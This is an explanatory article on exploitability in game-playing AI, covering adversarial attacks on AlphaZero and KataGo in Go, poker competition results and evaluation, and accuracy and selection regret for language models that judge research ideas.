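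The results also depended on how the responder trained. Timbers and colleagues tried a curriculum in which AlphaZero used one simulation per move at first, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This raised the responder's success rate to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, who later attacked a stronger Go program, read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with the full 800 simulations. By either reading, the earlier figures of 20% and 40% were much too low as estimates of how often an adversary could win.

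Some early Go exploits also depended on how computers count the score. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them from capture, and remove them before counting. Most computer Go systems skip this step and count whatever is on the board. In the first version of the paper, Timbers and colleagues found that their responder was winning games that people would have scored as wins for AlphaZero. The responder kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed, which let the game end while the responder's dead stones were still on the board.

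Passing was still a mistake under the rules AlphaZero was playing by. Its network evaluated the pass as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered this estimate to 0.23, but the search had already tried passing so many times that AlphaZero passed anyway. Timbers and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero had seen such boards only early in training and had since forgotten that passing there would lose. Even so, beating AlphaZero this way is weak evidence that it plays badly by human standards, and the 2022 figures may partly reflect the same behaviour.

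### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores the consequences. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

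The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position it liked, but it had no access to the network's internal weights. The training worked as follows:

1. Start the adversary with a random network and freeze KataGo.
2. Play games between them. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, since the adversary's own network would predict the wrong moves.
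3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, replace KataGo with a later version or let it search more.

The curriculum in the last step began with a weak version of KataGo from early in its training. The adversary also learned to predict details such as who would control each point on the board, so it could learn even from lost games. This helps avoid the problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess, where their responder apparently never beat the better-trained copies of the program.

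The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It relied on the same kind of scoring trick. KataGo passed while a few of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory, and under the computer rules those stones stopped the territory from counting.

Wang and colleagues answer the scoring objection in two ways. They point out that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as an input, and had its options for human-style scoring switched off. More convincingly, they blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves outside its secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games.

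They repeated the training against this patched version and got a different adversary, which captures living stones. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which wins under human scoring as well. A person can easily avoid this by capturing the small inner group first. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

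This *cyclic* adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched version. If it played each colour equally often, the first result implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. Training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. With a later estimate of KataGo's training compute, the share is 10%.

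Rerun, OpenAI's self-taught agent, had beaten OpenAI Five almost as consistently, but by playing Dota 2 better. The cyclic adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats both amateurs and strong professionals. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cycle on purpose, because an adversary that was simply stronger would not point to a specific weakness.

### Other programs and human imitators

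The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. These win rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally lose every game against programs this strong. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and these predictions would often have been wrong.

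People adapted the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players then used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

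KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Strong human players had therefore played against it for years without finding a plan that a person could learn from game records and use repeatedly.

### More search and adversarial training

The adversary's win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games (95% interval roughly 58% to 84%) when KataGo used ten million. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move throughout, and using more did not help.

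KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by *adversarial training*, training an agent on attacks against it. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

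*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with later networks and reports how much computing each attack used as well as its win rate. It defines an agent's robustness to training as the least computing needed to produce an adversary that beats the agent at a given rate while using no more computing per move than the agent does. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on this amount. An attacker could win about half the games by training an equal copy of the agent, so an attack is notable only if it wins that often with much less computing than was used to train the agent.

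| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's share of KataGo's training cost | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no adversarial training | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

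The compute totals include the training of any earlier adversary that an attack started from. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only about 293 more GPU-days to produce the one that beat the May 2024 network, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

The May 2024 network had received more adversarial training than the December 2023 network, but lost more often at both of the higher search levels. This shows that the extra training had not removed the weakness. The May 2024 network may not have been more exploitable, though, since each network faced a different adversary.

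The 91% result came from a different exploit. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. This "gift" attack works less well when KataGo searches more, but adversarial training on cyclic positions had not prevented it.

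### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had trained it on hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues also built an automatic version of this training, which resembles a small AlphaStar league. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. While training, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself.

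Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits. The final version also beat all eight earlier adversaries. Someone who saw only these results might have concluded the training had worked.

Tseng and colleagues then froze the final version and trained new adversaries against it, a test missing from the AlphaStar paper. One adversary started from a copy of the original adversary saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. It learned another form of that attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the final version. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence gave some protection when KataGo searched more. But the last adversary from the main sequence, which had trained for longer than the earlier ones, won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

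During the nine rounds, the adversaries trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo did poorly, which made those versions look robust. But the final adversary later beat all three, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. AlphaStar's main exploiters could have become less successful for the same reason.

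The successive attacks look very similar to a human player. They differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but the same simple defence works against all of them. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment would avoid the loss almost every time. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular examples of the attack instead of the general danger to a ring of stones.

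The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of its games against the final hardened version.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger collection of attacks might work, but this would require ways to find them with less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible approach, MADRID. It searches for situations that an agent handles badly, and it doesn't train an adversary to do so. Such a situation reveals a flaw, but it bounds exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about in a real game.

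### A different kind of network

KataGo and most similar programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. A vision transformer can connect distant parts of the board more directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one.

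Tseng and colleagues estimate that their transformer program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge these rings. Their experiment does not rule out that a much larger transformer would avoid the problem.

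The 78% win rate is weaker evidence than the attacks on KataGo that an exploit can be found with little computing. Including its earlier training, the adversary had used 4.7 times as much computing as the transformer program, although the additional training alone used less than the program did.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. A release in October 2025 added an optional memory for people who use KataGo to analyse games. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it is more likely to find that move again when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature is off by default, and it helps only after the user has explored far enough for KataGo to find the missed move.

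KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. KataGo has since released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, an analysis service, uses the strongest of them and reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That improvement is in ordinary positions, and the 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that changing the network design alone will stop cyclic attacks. The new networks therefore need to be tested against adversaries trained to beat them.

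In July 2026, KataGo lost to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, by two games to one. According to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points through ordinary strong play, mostly avoiding fights and securing territory, with no sign of a cyclic attack.

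The result was surprising because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly with the same handicap, but it is little evidence of KataGo's exploitability. According to the report, Shin started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. If Shin wins from such a position with perfect play, the game's value for KataGo is −1, and a loss does not fall short of that value. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, beat KataGo from an even start.

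## When the less exploitable strategy wins less

KataGo wins almost every ordinary game but is still highly exploitable. Low exploitability is also a poor guide to how much a strategy will win. It limits how much the strategy can lose, but a more exploitable rival may win more.

### The 2010 computer poker competition

In 2010 the Annual Computer Poker Competition held two events for two-player limit hold'em. The total bankroll event ranked programs by their average winnings against all other entrants. The instant runoff event removed the program with the lowest average, recalculated the averages among the rest, and repeated this until one program remained. A program can win the bankroll event by taking a lot from weak entrants, but those entrants drop out early in the runoff.

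The University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group lists the top three in each event on its news page (CPRG, 2010). Johanson and colleagues later calculated the exact exploitability of seven entries, including the two versions of Hyperborean that the Alberta group entered, one in each event.

| Program | Top-three finish | Result against Rockhopper (mb/g) | Exploitability (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
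| Hyperborean (runoff version) | 3rd in runoff | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | 2nd in bankroll | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2nd in runoff | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1st in runoff | – | 300 |
| GS6 | – | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | 1st in bankroll | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | – | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The top three in the runoff finished in order from most to least exploitable. Rockhopper beat Hyperborean by 3 mb/g, although a best response would have won 300 mb/g from Rockhopper and only 135 from Hyperborean.

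PULPO's strategy was not designed to approximate an equilibrium. It never randomised, which made it more exploitable but helped it win more from weak opponents. It lost to Rockhopper but won the bankroll event.

The other programs' results against Rockhopper, however, follow their exploitability fairly closely. Only two pairs of neighbours in the exploitability ranking are out of order, and the difference between the two versions of Hyperborean is within the margin of error. Littlerock, the most exploitable program, also lost the most.

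The 2016 no-limit competition may be another example. *ACPC 2016* (Waugh, 2016) corrected the results because the extra matches between the top programs had all used the same sequence of cards. After new matches, Slumbot finished second and Act1 third, a statistically significant order. Yet local best response won up to 4,020 mb/g from Slumbot and up to 3,302 from Act1, so Lisý and Bowling describe Act1 as the least exploitable bot they tested. This is weaker evidence than the 2010 results because both figures are lower bounds, and a better responder might reverse their order.

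### Exploitability and rank in Leduc poker

In 2009 Waugh compared exploitability with tournament results in Leduc poker, which is small enough to solve exactly. He entered 25 strategies, most of them solutions to simplified versions of the game, and each played all the others. Davis and colleagues report that exploitability had a correlation of only 0.15 with rank by total winnings, and 0.30 with rank in a runoff. Exploitability therefore accounted for about 2% and 9% of the variation in rank.

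One of the 25 strategies was an equilibrium of the full game. It won the runoff but came fourth on total winnings, behind three strategies that were exploitable for 271 to 388 thousandths of a bet per hand. A strategy exploitable for 620 came 12th on total winnings, although always folding, which is exploitable for 500, would have finished last in both rankings.

These correlations come from one pool of fixed strategies, all produced in much the same way. Exploitability would probably have affected the ranking more if the pool had included opponents trained to exploit the others.

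### Mistakes that an equilibrium does not punish

An equilibrium strategy does not adjust to an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium strategy still wins money from bad players, because some mistakes lose money even against an opponent who doesn't adjust to them.

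In the three-card game, if player 2 folds every king, a best response earns 1/6 per game, but an equilibrium player in the other seat earns only the game value of 1/18. Suppose player 2 instead plays the ace and king correctly but calls every bet with the queen. The queen cannot win a showdown, so each call turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 2. This strategy also has an exploitability of 1/6, but an equilibrium player earns the full amount against it.

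Waugh measured this with the *domination value*, the most a strategy can lose, beyond the game value, to an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. It is zero for the player who folds every king and 1/6 for the one who calls with every queen. In the Leduc tournament, its correlation with rank was 0.84 for total winnings and 0.87 for the runoff, far higher than the correlations for exploitability. This is probably because most entrants played roughly like an equilibrium, so they punished much the same mistakes. Calculating the domination value takes about as much work as solving the full game, so the measure is practical only in small games.

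Timbers and colleagues measured how much less an equilibrium strategy can win than a best response to the same opponent. They trained a simple reinforcement-learning agent that was slightly more exploitable in Leduc poker than random play. A near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 chips per game from it, about 30% of what a best response would have won. The corresponding figure in liar's dice was 87%, so the shortfall depends heavily on the game.

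It also depends on the opponent's habits. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) introduces eight weak Leduc players and calculates what an equilibrium strategy and a best response would win from each. The table shows the winnings against five of them, in chips per hand.

| Weak player | Equilibrium wins | Best response wins | Equilibrium's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder (folds 95% of the time) | 0.58 | 1.09 | 53% |
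| Calling station (always calls) | 0.64 | 1.47 | 44% |
| Random | 0.66 | 2.38 | 28% |
| Maniac (raises 95% of the time) | 0.37 | 2.37 | 15% |
| Nit (plays only strong cards) | 0.03 | 0.60 | 5% |

Averaged over all eight players, the equilibrium strategy wins 0.41 chips per hand, about 27% of the 1.53 that the best responses win. The nit folds far too often, yet it loses almost nothing to the equilibrium strategy. A best response can exploit this folding by bluffing more.

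### Opponents that do not adapt

Exploitability assumes an opponent who knows the whole strategy and can compute a best response to it. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, argue that this is too pessimistic for very large games, where opponents play too few hands to learn each other's weaknesses. According to the summaries that came with 17 of the programs in the 2010 competition, 15 of those programs played a fixed strategy throughout and only two tried to exploit their opponents.

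A player has less need to be unpredictable against fixed opponents. Ganzfried and his co-authors tried two ways of making a finished strategy more decisive. *Purification* makes it always take its most likely action, and *thresholding* removes only the actions below a chosen probability. If a strategy raises 70% of the time, calls 25% and folds 5%, purification makes it always raise, while thresholding at 10% makes it raise about 74% of the time and call 26%.

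Some rare actions protect a strategy from being exploited, but others are errors from solving a simplified game. Removing rare actions, as purification does, can therefore improve play. A program that used purification won the two-player no-limit bankroll event in 2010. Ganzfried and colleagues tested the method on 1.5 million random games with four actions per player. They solved each game with one action per player missing, then played the solution against an equilibrium of the full game. Purification improved the result in 17% of the games, worsened it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. They also proved that purification can do arbitrarily better or worse than the original strategy, depending on the game.

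Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 no-limit competition, used purification to fit within the disk limit. Lisý and Bowling could not include it in their tests, but they expected it to be highly exploitable.

Reducing exploitability can also make a strategy win less. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment with CFR-BR, the algorithm behind the Alberta group's 2012 program. A CFR-BR strategy was less exploitable than an ordinary CFR strategy from the same simplified game, but did worse in matches. CFR-BR trains a strategy against an opponent that can tell every hand apart. Its opponents in the matches were usually programs that also grouped hands together, so it was probably giving up winnings to guard against attacks they could not make.

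### Worst cases that are hard to find

A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position can lose every game once an opponent finds one way to beat it. This makes it exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, even though the winning line may be very hard to find.

Suppose that only one sequence of 40 moves beats the program, and the opponent has 35 options at each move. An opponent choosing at random would find that sequence about once in 35<sup>40</sup> (roughly 10<sup>62</sup>) games, while any opponent can beat the program that resigns.

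The same problem occurs in games with hidden information. Davis and colleagues describe one strategy that loses the maximum amount whenever the opponent starts with a particular action, and another that loses the same amount only against one complete opposing strategy, so both have the same exploitability. An opponent who learns during play would soon discover the action that beats the first, but might never find the complete strategy needed to beat the second by as much.

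### Responders of graded strength

Davis and colleagues propose testing a strategy against a range of opponents that try to exploit it with different degrees of skill. A *response function* $f$ takes the tested strategy $s$ and returns an opposing strategy $f(s)$. The test records the payoff

$$v_f(s)=u(s,f(s))$$

If $f$ returns the same opponent every time, $v_f$ is the average payoff against that opponent. If $f$ returns a best response, $v_f$ is the worst-case payoff used to calculate exploitability. Other response functions fall between these extremes.

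They call $f$ a *pretty-good response* if the responder never does better by reacting to the wrong strategy:

$$u_2(s,f(s))\ge u_2(s,f(s'))$$

for every other strategy $s'$, where $u_2$ is the responder's payoff. One way to build such a function is to give the responder a limited set of strategies and have it pick the best one. In rock-paper-scissors, a responder limited to rock and scissors can only tie with always-rock. It can also only tie with the player who throws rock half the time. Once it can throw paper, their payoffs drop to −1 and −0.25.

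A pretty-good response $f$ also guarantees that the tested strategy $s$ earns at least $v_f(s)$ on average against an opponent who uses $f$ but misjudges $s$.

Davis and colleagues ran their Leduc poker experiments with UCT, a search method that learns a response by playing sample games against the tested strategy. It responds at random when it has no samples, and its response approaches a best response as the number of samples grows. UCT does not meet the pretty-good condition exactly, so the results are empirical.

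They also adapted CFR to train strategies against UCT responders of a chosen strength. A strategy trained against a responder with 10,000 samples earned more than a near-equilibrium strategy against responders with up to 10,000 samples, and strategies trained against responders of other strengths showed the same pattern. These strategies were highly exploitable, and responders with many more samples beat them, but they lost only a little to the near-equilibrium strategy in direct matches.

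Which strategy is better therefore depends on how much the opponent can learn in time to exploit it. A graph of payoff against the number of samples the opponent has seen shows where the ranking changes, whereas exploitability gives only the payoff against an opponent who knows the strategy completely.

Training an adversary produces a similar graph. Timbers and colleagues used such a graph to distinguish a strategy that always folds from a briefly trained CFR+ strategy that is almost equally exploitable. The adversary only has to keep betting to beat a player who always folds, but to beat the CFR+ strategy it has to learn which actions work with which cards.

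Training time depends on the responder as well as on the tested strategy, so comparisons need the same responder, starting point and computing budget.

Training time also measures how hard it is to find a weakness, which can be much harder than using it. The cyclic attack on KataGo took a long training run to find, but a person then learned to use it unaided. Once an exploit is public, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects the agent.

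Timbers and colleagues treat exploitability and head-to-head results as complementary measures, for example when they compare two Go agents. They suggest that developers give match results more weight if outsiders won't have enough access to an agent to search for its worst case.

### Learning to exploit weak players

Some researchers try to build agents that win more from weak players and still play safely against strong ones. Murgoci and colleagues' 2026 agent, AlphaExploitem, does this by adapting to how its opponent plays. Its network receives the current hand and a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. One part of the network summarises each past hand, and another combines the summaries to guide the next decision. The agent trained against the eight weak Leduc players and many earlier versions of itself.

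The adaptive strategy won 1.10 chips per hand against the eight weak players it had trained against, while the equilibrium strategy won 0.41. Against 12 other weak players, the adaptive strategy won 1.16 and the equilibrium strategy won 0.53. The adaptive strategy's winnings were about 72% of what best responses would have earned against the first group and 60% against the second. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half came from adapting to the opponent.

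AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc poker. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it can exploit weak players without playing worse against strong ones. But an equilibrium player does not look for weaknesses. In the three-card game, even the player who folds every king does as well as possible against such an opponent.

The paper reports no best response to AlphaExploitem, so the agent's exploitability is unknown. Finding one would be harder than in ordinary Leduc poker because the agent's play depends on previous hands. An opponent could deliberately play badly until the agent adapts, then change strategy. None of the 20 weak Leduc players does this, since each follows the same rules throughout.

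### Three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from an equilibrium cannot gain by doing so, and therefore cannot hurt the player who stays with it. With three players, one player's mistake can hurt a second player and benefit the third.

For example, suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails, because a player who switched alone would lose 2. But if one player always chooses heads and the others always choose tails, the heads player loses 2 every round, even though every player is using an equilibrium strategy.

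All three players choosing at random is also an equilibrium, in which each averages 0. But choosing at random doesn't guarantee a player 0. If the other two both switch to tails, the random player differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. No other strategy has a better worst case, because the other two can both choose whichever side the player chooses less often.

Researchers can still calculate NashConv for these games. A value of zero means no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, but it does not limit how much a player can lose when others change theirs. To define a worst case for one strategy, researchers must also decide whether the other players may coordinate against it.

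The 2010 competition included three-player limit hold'em and ranked the entrants by their winnings. According to CPRG, the Alberta group's program won both events.

### Pluribus against professionals

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, and it searches ahead during play. Even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose in a six-player game, so Brown and Sandholm judged Pluribus by its winnings against strong human players. In the main test, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days at a table with five professionals.

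Luck makes such a test difficult. Over 10,000 hands, the standard error would be 50 mb/g even if results varied no more than in two-player limit hold'em, and no-limit results usually vary more. A strong professional aims to win 50 mb/g, so the raw winnings could easily fail to distinguish a strong player from one who only breaks even.

When Lisý and Bowling tested no-limit bots, they replayed each deal with the seats swapped. They also averaged the result over all the hands the bot might have held, given how it had played, instead of counting only its actual hand. Together, the two methods narrowed their confidence intervals by about 20%, as much as playing about 1.6 times as many hands would have. Replaying deals works less well with people, who may remember the cards.

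Brown and Sandholm used a method called AIVAT, which adjusts the winnings for good and bad luck. It uses an estimate $V$ of how much each situation is worth to the player. If $w$ is the amount won, the adjusted result is

$$w'=w-\sum_t\left[V(\text{outcome}_t)-\mathbb{E}\,V(\text{outcome}_t)\right]$$

where each $t$ is a random event, such as a deal of cards. For example, suppose the estimated value is 6 big blinds for a pair of aces and 0 for an average hand. If a player is dealt aces and wins 10 big blinds, this adjustment reduces the result to 4. AIVAT can make the same kind of adjustment for the program's own random choices, because their probabilities are known.

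The adjustments average zero over all possible outcomes, so they do not favour either side. This is true even if the estimates are poor, although better estimates remove more noise.

After these adjustments, Pluribus won 48 mb/g with a standard error of 25. A program that only broke even would do this well about 3% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals it faced, but the test did not measure how much it would lose to players who had months to study its strategy or who worked together against it.

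## Scoring learned research judgment against known outcomes

Researchers have begun to train language models to judge research ideas. Given two papers, methods or planned experiments, the model predicts, without seeing the results, which will turn out better. The usual score is accuracy, the share of cases it predicts correctly.

Like a win rate, accuracy is an average over cases that someone selected. If $q(x)$ is the share of test cases of type $x$ and $a(x)$ is the judge's accuracy on them, its overall accuracy is $\sum_x q(x)\,a(x)$. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones. It scores 91% if nine-tenths of the test pairs are easy, and 59% if nine-tenths are close.

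### Predicting citations and journals

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a family of models called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 on the preprint server arXiv, matching papers from the same subfield that appeared at about the same time. The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks a paper, and training rewards it when that paper has more citations.

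The table gives the accuracy of an openly available model, Qwen3-30B, before and after this training. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the same period and fields as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
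| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| 160 pairs of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| 611 pairs with different peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs with different amounts of online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge improved on later papers and, to a lesser extent, in fields it had not trained on. On the main test, its score was close to the 81.6% scored by GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model without this training.

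These figures depend on how Tong and colleagues chose the pairs. In the main test, one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. For the peer-review test, they kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions to a machine-learning conference, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Wide gaps make the labels more reliable, but someone choosing among their own ideas probably has to compare ideas that are closer in quality.

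Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They reduced each article to a short pitch with its question and theory but no methods, results or names, and trained models to predict from the pitch which tier of journal had published the article. Experts had sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, so chance accuracy is 25%. The best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

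In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the articles where they did not tie, while the best trained model was right on 59.2% of all articles. Eleven general models averaged 31.1%. Each article had only about three expert ratings. The trained models had also learned from 4,479 labelled examples from the same tier system, so part of their lead may come from practice at this particular task.

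Two further tests in management show how accuracy can drop. A model trained on articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the new articles, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the ideas, their GPT-4.1 judge fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller version fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller judge had apparently learned a lot from how the full pitches described an idea.

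*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) asks models to score 300 published papers in six fields from 0 to 100. The correct score is a weighted sum of seven measures. Citations count for 29.5% and the journal's standing for 15.3%. Another 10.1% depends on how many authors a paper has and how many countries they come from, which is weak evidence of how good the idea is. Gao and colleagues derived the weights from 998 papers in quantum physics and applied them unchanged to the other fields, including medicine and finance.

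The ten models tested generally did better when they could query bibliographic databases. This may not mean they judged the papers better, because the correct scores come largely from the same databases.

### Predicting experimental results

A judge can also learn from the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers and counted as better the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it consult summaries of earlier papers. It picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while GPT-4.1 without this training, given the same summaries, did so in about 52%.

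On 45 pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five specialists scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. Wen and colleagues also selected the most accurate specialist on each topic after the fact, and these specialists scored 60.0%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models on a similar task with results from public leaderboards, and these models matched or beat frontier models. The researchers warn that the leaderboard records may contain errors, and they have not yet measured how much the trained models help people choose ideas.

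Published comparisons usually show which method won, but a researcher may also need to know by how much. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose ideas for changing working machine-learning programs and then implement them. Five models then predicted each program's new score from the idea and the altered code. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 ideas from eight tasks.

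The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the real changes ($R^2 = 0.49$). The weakest predictor, Kimi K3, had an $R^2$ of 0.13. All five models underestimated large changes.

Here too, results on individual tasks differ widely from the average. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse, so that the outcomes would be spread more evenly. A real list of candidates contains only ideas that someone hopes will help, and telling those apart may be harder.

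### Selection regret

Accuracy does not measure how much a wrong choice costs. Selection regret does. It is the true value of the best option available minus the true value of the option chosen:

$$R=\max_i v_i - v_j$$

where $v_i$ is the value of option $i$ and $j$ is the judge's choice.

Suppose a laboratory has five ideas for improving a program and can run only one. Idea A would raise the program's score by 10 points, B by 9, C by 2, D by 1 and E by 0. Three judges rank the ideas, and the laboratory would run the first choice of whichever judge it followed.

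| Judge's ranking, best first | Pairs in the right order | Gain from first choice | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 9 of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C, A, B, D, E | 8 of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| A, E, D, C, B | 4 of 10 | 10 | 0 |

The judge that picks C orders 80% of the pairs correctly, yet it does worse than a random choice, which would gain 4.4 points on average and have a regret of 5.6. The judge that picks A gets most pairs wrong but has zero regret. Counting how often a judge picks the best idea would not distinguish the first two judges, since both miss it, although one has eight times the regret of the other.

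If the laboratory runs only C, it sees a gain of 2 points and may conclude that the judge chose well. To learn the regret, it must also run the rejected ideas. Running B as well would show that the regret is at least 7, and running all five would show that it is 8. A rejected idea that turns out better gives a lower bound on regret, much as an opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability.

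Noise in the experiments can make a judge's regret look larger than it is. If five ideas were equally good, one would still score highest by luck, and a judge that picked another would appear to have positive regret. Repeating each experiment reduces this error.

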